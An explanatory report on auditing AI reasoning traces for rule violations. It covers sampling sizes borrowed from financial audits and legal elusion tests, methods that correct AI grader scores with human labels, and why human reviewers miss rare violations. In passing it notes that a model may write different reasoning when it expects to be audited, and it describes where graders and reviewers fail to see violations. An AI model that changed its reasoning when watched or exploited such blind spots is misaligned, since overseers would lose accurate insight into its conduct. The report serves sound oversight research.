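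Reweighting is valid even if the grader is poor, as long as the draw within each group is random and the auditor knows the size of each group. But sampling more heavily just below the threshold improves the estimate only if misses cluster there. If misses were spread evenly over the unflagged traffic, the typical error would be about a third larger than with simple random sampling. Auditors can also tighten the estimate by using the scores of unreviewed traces, but that requires a different method.

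### Separate samples for separate tasks

Grouping by task, which statisticians call stratifying, makes sure every kind of work appears in the sample. Suppose checking invoices makes up 10% of the company's traffic. A simple random sample of 100 traces would usually include between 5 and 15 invoice traces, while a stratified one would include exactly 10.

A clean random sample supports a weaker claim about each task than about all tasks combined. If the company has ten equally common tasks, 3,000 clean traces include about 300 from each, which is only enough to show that the violation rate for any one task is below about 1%. Showing that each rate is below 0.1% would take 30,000 clean reviews, or nearly six years at 100 a week. The overall rate could also hide a bad task. If 1% of unflagged invoice traces contained a violation and no other unflagged traces did, the overall rate would be 0.1%.

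A better use of strata is to put more reviews where an undetected violation would do the most harm. The company might sample payment approvals five times as heavily as draft emails, then reweight the results to estimate the overall violation rate. This assumes the auditor can classify the traces correctly before anyone reads them.

### How financial auditors set a sample size

Auditors of US federal agencies test whether staff follow financial controls, such as having an authorised person initial every invoice. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office and a council of inspectors general, calls each failure to follow a control a deviation. The auditor chooses a confidence level, a tolerable deviation rate and an expected deviation rate. The tolerable rate is the highest the auditor would accept without changing the assessment of the control, and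 the expected rate is the one the auditor thinks likely.

For a tolerable rate of 5% and 90% confidence, the manual gives these sample sizes:

| Sample size | Acceptable number of deviations |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

The first row is the zero-failure calculation with 10% in place of 5%. If 5% of invoices lacked initials, the chance that all 45 sampled invoices had them would be 0.95⁴⁵, or 9.9%. With 44 invoices it would be 10.5%, just above the 10% limit. For 95% confidence, GAO/CIGIE use 58 items, and *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates US company auditors, gives an example with 60.

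The expected rate determines which row to use. If staff fail to initial 2% of invoices, the control is within the 5% tolerance. But a sample of 45 would be clean only 40% of the time, so the auditor would usually reject a satisfactory control. With 158 items and up to four deviations allowed, the control would pass 79% of the time.

The company would have the same difficulty with its target of 0.1%. Although its true residual risk is 0.039%, 3,000 random traces would all be clean only 31% of the time. To have about an 80% chance of passing, it would need to plan for roughly 11,800 reviews and allow up to six violations, which would take more than two years at 100 reviews a week. Therefore, 3,000 reviews is the minimum that could support the claim, but too few to plan on unless the auditor expects almost no misses.

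When a sample has too many deviations, GAO/CIGIE tell auditors using the standard tables not to keep adding items until it passes. Suppose an auditor draws 45 items, finds one deviation, adds 33 items without finding another, and accepts the control because the table also allows one deviation in 78 items. For a control that fails 5% of the time, this second chance raises the risk of wrongly accepting it from 10% to 14%. An AI auditor who checks the pooled total every week and stops when it looks good makes the same mistake repeatedly. The auditor needs to either fix the sample size in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

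Under *AS 2315*, financial auditors should also ordinarily count an item as a deviation if they can apply neither the planned procedure nor a suitable alternative. This rule would matter for AI traces that run to millions of tokens. If reviewers skipped one such trace and the other 99 were clean, counting it as a violation would raise the upper limit from 3% to 4.7%. Replacing it with a shorter trace would leave the longest and perhaps riskiest work out of the sample.

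### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers in US civil cases often have to search millions of documents for those that are "responsive", meaning relevant to the other side's requests. Software ranks the documents, and people read only the most promising ones. An elusion test takes a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many responsive ones eluded the search. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, calls the test an increasingly popular form of validation, partly because other methods become burdensome when responsive documents are rare.

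In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.*, the parties disputed whether to run such a test. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the discarded documents. The defendants proposed discussing further steps if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The defendants' approach depends on the plaintiffs noticing a gap in what they received, much as an auditor who reads only flagged reasoning depends on missed cases leaving some trace in the review queue.

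Sample sizes in legal review are closer to what an AI audit needs. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* recommends sampling 6,000 of the documents that a keyword search excludes. By the rule of three, a sample that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any kind of document that makes up at least one in 2,000 of those excluded. The guidelines also acknowledge that when responsive documents are extremely rare, a sample of any practical size may be too imprecise, and the parties then need other evidence.

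A low elusion rate doesn't prove that the search worked, because even a grader that caught none of the company's violations would leave a rate of only 0.1%. The auditor has to compare the estimated misses with the catches. If the grader catches 61 violations a week, a random sample of 100 clean traces is consistent with a catch rate as low as 2%, and a sample of 3,000 is consistent with one as low as 38%.

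An elusion test can also miss the reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical search in which reviewers marked 250,000 documents responsive and 750,000 non-responsive, and left 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are responsive, so the search seems to have found 76% of the responsive documents. But samples of the other two groups show that reviewers rejected 300,000 responsive documents and accepted 25,000 non-responsive ones, which means the search actually found 37%.

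Real cases show similar gaps. An ACEDS article reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test estimated the share of relevant documents found at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection estimated it at 64%. Its writer has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, in several cases where this issue arose. Still, the courts in two of those cases, concerning Uber and insulin prices, rejected elusion tests as the only validation.

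Both courts followed a design that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). It uses samples of 500 documents that the review found responsive, 500 that people rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. An expert reads all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from, and the parties scale up the results to estimate the share of responsive documents that the review found. Under the order, 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely duplicates.

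The company could copy two parts of this. It could mix the 100 random traces with the 400 flagged ones and hide the scores, because reviewers might read a trace less carefully if they expected it to be clean. It could also have a second reviewer check some of the dismissed traces. If reviewers recognise 80% of violations, they wrongly dismiss about 12 a week, and a dismissed trace is about 90 times as likely to contain a violation as an unflagged one.

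### Where the comparison with AI reasoning fails

Both professions tolerate far more failures than an AI company could. A 5% tolerable rate would allow 5,000 violations a week in the running example. Financial auditors can accept that rate partly because, as *AS 2315* notes, a missing approval doesn't necessarily mean that the payment was wrong. In the AI audit, a violation is itself the failure that the auditor is looking for. Federal auditors can also accept 90% confidence in these tests because they have other evidence about the same accounts.

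The legal formula needs more violations than a typical AI sample contains. If the company sampled 2,000 unflagged traces from one week, the sample size used in the *Broiler Chicken* order, it would have a 46% chance of finding no violations and estimating its catch rate at 100%, when the true rate is 61%. If it found one violation, the estimate would be 55%, and if it found two, 38%.

AI traffic also changes faster. A legal search covers a fixed collection of documents and a financial audit covers a fixed period, but an AI auditor usually also wants to know about next week's reasoning, possibly from a model that has just changed. GAO/CIGIE's advice on agencies with several offices is a partial guide. Auditors may treat the offices as one population if their controls belong to a single system, but should sample them separately if local differences are too great. Two versions of a model may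 share a grader and principles but still behave differently enough to need separate samples.

The hardest difference to overcome is that some omissions from a reasoning trace can't be found in any other record. *AS 2315* warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, so they might look for unrecorded sales in shipping documents. An AI auditor can similarly find omitted actions by comparing a trace with the log of what the model did. But if a consideration influenced the model's answer and never appeared in its written reasoning, the auditor has no such record to check. Even reading all 100,000 traces would show only how often the written reasoning breaks a principle. The model may also write its reasoning differently if it can predict that it will be audited.

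## Can AI grades make a few human labels go further?

An auditor who has people label 100 randomly chosen traces can also use the AI grader's scores for the other 99,900. The auditor uses the disagreements between the grader and the reviewers on those 100 traces to correct the grader's total for all 100,000. This makes each human label more informative when violations are common. But when violations are as rare as in the running example, most of the gain disappears, and some corrections give worse estimates than the human labels alone.

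Using the grader's total without correction is even worse. At a 1% false-positive rate, the company's grader flags 1,074 traces a week, more than ten times the true number of violations. Raw scores can mislead even when a grader agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a grader that was in "substantial agreement" with human raters, but its raw scores made a nonexistent effect look highly significant.

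### The basic correction

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 traces, and people label 100 of them picked at random:

| In the sample of 100 | Violation | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 | 5 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 85 |

Count a violation as 1 and a clean trace as 0, for both the human and the AI label. Then:

corrected rate = AI average over all traces + average of (human − AI) in the sample

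The two misses each contribute +1 and the five false alarms each contribute −1, so the average difference is −3%. The corrected rate is 12% − 3% = 9%, compared with 10% from the human labels alone. The corrected rate is lower because flagged traces happened to make up 13% of the sample instead of 12%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its estimates are right on average however poor the grader is, provided the labelled traces are a random subset. If people had labelled only flagged traces, they would have found the five false alarms but neither of the misses.

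The correction reduces the typical error (the standard deviation of the estimate) from 3.0 percentage points to 2.6, as if people had labelled 128 traces instead of 100. A refinement called PPI++ does better by giving the grader only as much influence as it deserves:

corrected rate = human average in the sample + weight × (AI average over all traces − AI average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight here is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 9.4% with a typical error of 2.3 points. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take nearly 180 of them.

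### Dividing out the grader's error rates

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Flags come from violations the grader catches and clean traces it wrongly flags, so if both error rates are known, the auditor can work backwards:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

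In the small example, the grader caught 8 of 10 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean traces, so the corrected estimate is (12% − 5.6%) ÷ (80% − 5.6%), or 8.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to AI graders and adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the labelling effort between estimating the two error rates.

The method becomes unstable when violations are rare, because the numerator is then a small difference between two larger numbers. The company's grader flags 1.074% of traces, has a 1% false-positive rate and catches 75% of violations. The formula correctly gives 0.1%, or 100 violations a week. But the company has to measure the false-positive rate, and small mistakes have large effects:

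| Measured false-positive rate | Estimated violations a week |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 235 |
| 1.0% | 100 |
| 1.1% | −35 |

A weak grader also makes the denominator small. If it catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 40% of clean traces, the auditor divides by the difference, 0.2, which multiplies any error in the numerator by five. Chen and colleagues simulated a grader this weak and found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots, with human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide under Rogan–Gladen, which makes them almost uninformative, and 27 to 30 points wide under PPI++.

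Rogan–Gladen's one attraction is that an auditor could measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them, but this works only if the rates stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions, using AI judges that separated right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. Reusing one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that pointed in the wrong direction. A company that updates its model could make the same mistake by keeping the old error rates.

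The table compares the methods on the company's traffic, assuming that people label 3,000 random traces and the grader has a 1% false-positive rate. The true number of violations is 100 a week.

| Method | Typical error, in violations a week |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 58 |
| Basic correction | 185 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 56 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 250 |

The basic correction triples the error because of false alarms. The grader will wrongly flag about 30 of the 3,000 labelled traces, but the number could easily be 25 or 35 by chance. Each labelled trace represents 33 traces in the full traffic, so five extra false alarms would lower the estimate by about 170 violations. PPI++ avoids this increase in error by giving the AI grades a weight of only 0.07, so they can improve the estimate only slightly. In practice, the auditor would also have to estimate that weight from a sample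 with about three violations.

### How many human labels AI grades can replace

What a grader can save depends on R², the squared correlation between its grades and the human ratings. An R² of 0 means the grades don't help predict human ratings, and an R² of 1 means they predict them perfectly. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses it to plan studies in which AI rates every item and people rate a random subset. If an auditor wants the precision that a given number of human ratings would provide alone, then however many items the AI rates:

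fewest human ratings needed = ratings needed without AI × (1 − R²)

With an R² of 0.7, for example, an auditor who wants the precision of 200 human ratings needs at least 60 of them, however many items the AI grades. With 2,000 AI grades, the auditor needs 65, so further AI grades would add almost nothing. With an R² of 0.1, AI grades are little use in any quantity. Matching the precision of 100 human ratings takes 95 human ratings with 200 AI grades, and 92 with 400.

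Kim also asks whether people should rate more items where the AI is less reliable. The worked design has two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the target is again the precision of 200 human ratings. The best plan needs 94 human ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A bad split of 150 and 45 needs 195. But sampling both groups at the same rate would need only about 101 by the same formula, so nearly all the saving comes from having AI grades at all. Across the designs Kim compared, splitting the sample by group saved at most 12.9%, when the R² values were 0.8 and 0.1. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%.

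The company's grader ranks traces very well, but its R² is poor. If the auditor uses only the grader's flags at a 1% false-positive rate, R² is about 0.05, because 93% of the flags are false. Using the full scores, converted to probabilities, raises R² to about 0.24. To match 3,000 random reviews, the company would still need about 2,850 reviews with the flags or 2,290 with the scores.

Arawjo suggests a rule of thumb that a grader is worth using in such corrections if R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if R² is below 0.2. Kim is more generous, arguing that even a modest R² reduces the human work. Kim's formula is right if the auditor knows R², but estimating R² takes a pilot study, and a pilot with hardly any violations can't measure it well. If the pilot overestimates R², the auditor will order too few human reviews and get less precision than planned.

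### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Sometimes an auditor doesn't need an estimate, only a decision on whether a model's failure rate is below an agreed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that keeps the chance of passing a bad model to about 5%, despite the grader's mistakes. It works as follows:

1. People label a small random sample, and the grader grades the same cases. The auditor uses them to estimate the catch rate and the false-positive rate.
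2. The auditor works out what share of cases the grader would flag if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit.
3. The auditor lowers that share to allow for chance, including the uncertainty in both error rates.
4. The grader grades a much larger set. The model passes if the grader flags a smaller share than the lowered figure.

The calibration sample has to contain both failures and successes. Uncertainty in the two error rates can greatly reduce the test's power, the chance that a good model passes. The table applies the formulas from *Noisy but Valid* to a model that fails 15% of the time, with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 AI grades.

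| Grader | Power with human labels alone | Power with AI grades | Power if the error rates were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 79% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 20% | 79% | 42% | Nearly 100% |

The test works much worse with the weaker grader than with no grader. It loses power because 100 labels, about 15 of them failures, give only a rough estimate of how often the grader makes mistakes. If the auditor knew those rates exactly, the test would almost always pass the model, even though the grader made just as many mistakes. Feng and colleagues call the power lost to this uncertainty the "Oracle Gap". They also found that PPI methods usually had more power than their own test, which they defend as more informative about the grader.

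They derive a condition for when the AI grades help. Write *c* for the catch rate, *f* for the false-positive rate, *r* for the true failure rate and *L* for the limit. With large samples, the test beats human labels alone only if:

(*c* − *f*)² > [*L*² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *r* + (1 − *L*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *r*)] ÷ [*r*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 0.2% of its traces contain a violation. With a true rate of 0.1% and the grader's 1% false-positive rate, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 10.6, so the company should use its human labels alone. According to the paper, its approximations may also lose accuracy when failures are rare, so the zero-failure bound is safer in such cases.

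### Putting bounds on the grader's errors

If a small sample gives only a rough idea of the grader's error rates, the auditor could still rule out implausible values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate, the catch rate and the false-positive rate together. They choose the combination that best explains both the human labels and the AI grades, while keeping each error rate within a range. The method therefore needs only bounds on the error rates, which could come from outside knowledge. In the paper, the bounds come from the human labels, as 75% credible intervals (ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption).

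The bounds make the estimate steadier but can bias it if they are wrong. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, they reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best comparable methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also divided cases by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. With more labels, the other methods become steady without bounds, while any bias from a fixed, wrong bound remains.

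The auditor learns little about rare violations from bounds based on the labels. If the company labels 500 random traces and finds no violations, the 75% interval for the catch rate runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, the same as the neutral starting assumption gave before any labeling. If the grader wrongly flagged five of the 500, the interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 1.8%, which is eleven times as wide as the base rate. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, errors in the false-positive rate matter most. At the company's base rate, a small error in that rate biases the estimate 999 times as much as an equal error in the catch rate. An auditor with outside evidence should therefore use it to estimate the false-positive rate more precisely.

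### Auditing continuously

All of these methods assume that the auditor decides in advance when to stop, so they don't account for an auditor who checks the results every week and stops when they look good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method whose conclusions hold whenever the auditor stops.

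As each item arrives, one or more AI graders score it. The software uses the scores to set a probability of human review, then selects the item with that probability. If an item with a 2% chance of review is selected, its human label counts 50 times. If it isn't selected, the label counts zero times, so on average it counts once. The AI prediction fills in for unreviewed items, and the same weighting cancels the prediction's errors on average.

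To turn this into a range, the auditor places a running bet against every possible failure rate. The bet against the true rate is fair, so its stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold. The auditor discards each rate whose bet has grown that much, and the remaining rates form a 95% confidence range. Because the 5% limit holds however long the bet runs, the auditor can check the range as often as necessary.

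This argument requires every item to have a review probability above a fixed minimum. The software must set that probability before anyone knows the human label, and must record it. The graders don't need to be accurate, unbiased or independent of one another. A bad grader widens the range but doesn't invalidate it. The company's rule of reviewing the top 500 traces would not meet the first requirement, because traces below the cut-off have no chance of review.

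Gao and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 10,000 items with three graders. They made the graders fail in three ways:

- **Bias:** all three graders scored every item too high.
- **Correlation:** the correlation between the graders' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, so a second opinion added little.
- **Joint failure:** on the same 8% of items, all three graders responded in reverse to a hidden factor that influenced the human labels.

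In every case, the range contained the true rate throughout the stream in at least 95% of runs, and the method still needed fewer human labels than the other methods. The savings on real data were moderate. Measuring how often an AI judge agreed with people about chatbot answers, with a range ten points wide, took about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the next best method. Estimating the share of misinformation in news headlines took 616 labels, compared with 742.

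The method sends each item to human review with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its human label, so people are more likely to see the items whose labels are hardest to predict. In the simulations, choosing items by how much the graders disagreed instead was markedly worse than choosing them uniformly at random.

For rare violations, this targeting could help far more than correcting the total. Kim's 12.9% ceiling doesn't apply, because it holds only if human ratings vary equally in each group, and nearly all the uncertainty about the company's traces is among the high scores. If the company knew the example's curves, the ideal rule would give the invoice trace a 15% chance of review and a trace scoring 0 about a 1 in 600 chance. With 500 reviews a week, the typical error in the weekly total would fall from about 141 violations to 45. But reviewers would catch only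 about 12 violations a week, compared with 65 when they read the top 500.

These figures are a best case. The company would have to learn the rule from human labels, few of which would be violations, and the real datasets Gao and colleagues used had average rates of about 0.52 to 0.62. Their guarantee also assumes that the traffic doesn't change and that human labels contain no errors. An auditor can stop at any time but can't apply the result to a new model.

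### Violations the grader cannot see

Suppose 20 of the company's 100 weekly violations are of a kind that the grader scores exactly like clean traces. For that kind, the catch rate equals the false-positive rate, so the grades add nothing to the estimate and the auditor can rely only on the random human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction is undefined because it divides by the difference between the two rates, which is zero. R² is also 0, so by Kim's formula the grades save no human ratings, and the best weight for them in PPI++ is 0.

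Targeted review makes this worse because it rarely checks traces with low scores, and invisible violations have low scores. Under the ideal rule above, an invisible violation with a score of −1 would have about a 1 in 2,800 chance of review, and would add about 2,800 to the estimate if it were drawn. The typical error in the estimate for this kind would be about 195 violations a week, compared with 63 if the company picked its 500 reviews evenly. A higher minimum review probability reduces this error but leaves fewer reviews for suspicious traces.

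An estimate can also miss defects that the AI grader noticed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that took food and drink orders, with an automated check meant to catch bad conversations. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 defects. Because it gave every conversation the same result, no correction based on it could recover the true rate. Yet in 125 of a later set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug. The check didn't use those notes because its designers had set it to flag a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An auditor in that position could get a useful estimate by using the notes as the AI grade and having people label a random sample of conversations.

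## How reliable are the human reviewers?

The methods for combining AI grades with human labels treat the labels as the truth, but reviewers miss some violations and confirm others that aren't there. In the running example, the 500 highest-scoring traces contain 65 of the week's 100 violations. If reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they read, then:

100 violations × 65% flagged × 80% recognised = 52 confirmed

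The audit as a whole therefore catches 52% of violations, not 65%. If reviewers also wrongly confirm 2% of clean traces, the 435 clean traces in the queue produce about nine false confirmations, and the company logs 61 confirmed violations for the week. Because 61 is close to the true 65, the company's measured precision looks almost right, even though reviewers missed 13 violations and wrongly confirmed about nine clean traces.

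False confirmations do far more damage in a random sample of unflagged traces. If the company moves 100 of its 500 weekly reviews to such a sample, the other 400 reviews cover 61 of the 100 violations, and 39 go unflagged. Reviewers would wrongly confirm about two of the random traces each week, while a real missed violation would turn up only about twice a year. Extrapolating from two false confirmations a week to all unflagged traffic, the company would estimate about 2,000 missed violations instead of 39. If a second, independent reviewer with the same 2% error rate had to agree, false confirmations would fall to 0.04% of clean traces, which is still about as common as the real misses. Several people should therefore examine every apparent violation in the random sample, which is feasible because there are only a few each week.

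### People miss more when targets are rare

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of searches. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10%, and 30% at 1%. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, and many later experiments have found it.

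Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

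How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* bases this finding on millions of trials. Reviewers in an audit with ten principles could similarly be good at spotting invented evidence but miss a kind of violation that comes up once a year.

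In the running example, 13% of the traces in the review queue contain a violation, compared with 0.04% of unflagged traces. If the 2005 figures carried over, reviewers would miss about one in six violations in the queue and 30% or more of those in a separate pile of random traces. At a 30% miss rate, finding no violations in 3,000 random traces would support an upper limit of about 0.14% on the violation rate, not 0.1%. This is another reason to mix the random traces into the queue, where violations are more common.

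False confirmations may also fall when real misses are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes people becoming less willing to report a target when targets are rare, which lowers both hits and false alarms. But the 2% rate would have to fall about 50-fold for false confirmations in the random sample to be as rare as real misses.

### Does the effect apply to reading?

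These experiments used images, so they can't show how many violations people miss when they read reasoning. The effect isn't limited to still images, though. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Some of the likely causes could also affect readers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer's attention could easily wander too by the twentieth clean trace of the day.

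On the other hand, people in one of Becker and colleagues' experiments took less than three seconds on average to decide that a target was absent. A trace reviewer has 15 minutes and must compare claims with evidence. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people could avoid many misses if they had a chance to correct hasty answers. Reviewers get that chance when they have to write down their reasons.

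Haste is probably not the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues describe another experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening images stay in view until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older studies of vigilance. Reasoning traces stay in view too, so radiology is the closer comparison. It is reasonable to expect some low-prevalence effect in trace review, but an auditor should measure its size rather than use the figures from visual search.

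### How people miss defects in AI work

People can also look in the right place and still miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the tests provided. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. They then traced how far people got in 71 cases with silent defects:

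| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39%. They most often failed because they ran a check that didn't expose the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

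Participants' confidence was little help in finding these failures. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. An auditor could give unusually quick dismissals a second look.

Rarity can't explain these misses, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a silent or an obvious defect. But the participants were trying to finish a task, whereas an audit reviewer's only job is to find violations. The fix rate also depended heavily on the defect, at 8% in one task and 75% in another. The results are therefore useful for understanding how oversight fails, but not for estimating how often reviewers miss violations.

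Better evidence can help a great deal. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, asked 18 software-engineering graduate students to judge whether updates to an AI agent's reusable instructions and code had broken anything. Each student judged 60 updates, for 1,080 judgments in all, under three conditions:

| What the student saw | Median time | Agreement between students (Fleiss' kappa) |
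|---|---|---|
| The change alone | 95 seconds | 0.34 |
| The change and three records of the agent at work | 83 seconds | 0.46 |
| The change and a set of automated tests with their results | 61 seconds | 0.61 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Accuracy was 54.8% with the change alone and 84.6% with the tests. About half the updates were harmful, so the first figure is barely better than guessing. The published rates for misses and false alarms are inconsistent, so it is unclear how much each improved. Because harmful updates were so common in the sample, the study also provides little evidence about finding rare violations.

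The number of errors a reviewer expects can determine whether they check anything, although the clearest 2026 experiment on this used AI reviewers, not people. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model check short financial briefs written by another model. The reviewer could look up each of nine figures in company filings. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, but the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when Lijo gave it the true rate.

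The AI reviewer behaved sensibly given its instructions, which put a price on each lookup and each missed error. At those prices, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo says the experiment shows nothing directly about people. But in pipelines that use an AI reviewer before the human one, an outdated base rate in the instructions could stop the AI reviewer from checking.

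### Why raw agreement is misleading

Auditors often test reviewers and graders by how often they agree, but when violations are rare, two judges can agree on nearly everything simply by calling nearly everything clean. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, provide a good example. They gave AI agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers, and an automatic detector recorded whether the agent had double-checked a result. One of the researchers then judged the same question for 81 traces:

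| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: did not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector: checked** | 4 | 12 |
| **Detector: did not check** | 2 | 63 |

They agreed on 67 of the 81 traces, or 83%. But a detector that always answered "did not check" would have agreed on 75, or 93%, without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa, the version of the measure for two judges, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

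The detector labeled 16 traces "checked" and the reviewer labeled six. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed about 76% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 0.29, which Adeniji and colleagues call only fair. Most disagreements arose because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

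The human label was unreliable too. Two other people labelled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any earlier labels, and their kappa with each other was also 0.29. If people can't agree on what counts as checking, the auditor needs a clearer definition, because a better detector won't solve the problem.

Another weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common violations are. Suppose two of the company's reviewers independently recognise 80% of violations and wrongly confirm 2% of clean traces. In the flagged queue, they would agree on 92% of traces, with a kappa of 0.65. In a random sample of unflagged traces, they would agree on 96%, but kappa would be 0.01, even though the reviewers are equally skilled in both cases. An auditor should therefore publish the full table of counts, or at least say how often reviewers agree on the traces that either of them confirmed. In this example,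 that rate would be about half in the queue and less than 2% in the random sample.

### Why reviewers should judge before seeing the grader's verdict

A reviewer who sees the grader's verdict first may simply accept it. Adeniji and colleagues' first reviewer could see the automatic labels while checking 90 traces, and confirmed every label in one step for 67 of them. This reviewer agreed with the detector in all 19 comparable cases on whether the agent had recovered from a wrong calculator result, while the two reviewers who worked blind agreed with it in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18. Blinding may not explain the whole difference, because the team had also revised the detector using some of the first reviewer's traces. In medical imaging, *The message matters* found that changing a computer's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers.

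The results from Yi and colleagues may partly reflect the same problem. The automated tests came with their verdicts, which were right about 90% of the time in a separate audit of 600 updates. Students who copied the verdicts would probably have scored higher than the group's 84.6%. Copying would also have raised the students' agreement with one another without making their judgments independent.

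Reviewers still need the evidence. In the invoice case, the reviewer should have the scans, the bank statement and the log of what the model did, but not the score of 3.1 or the grader's explanation. After recording a verdict, the reviewer could read the grader's comments and revise the verdict, and the audit would keep both versions. The auditor could use the first verdict to test the grader and the second to decide what to do about the trace.

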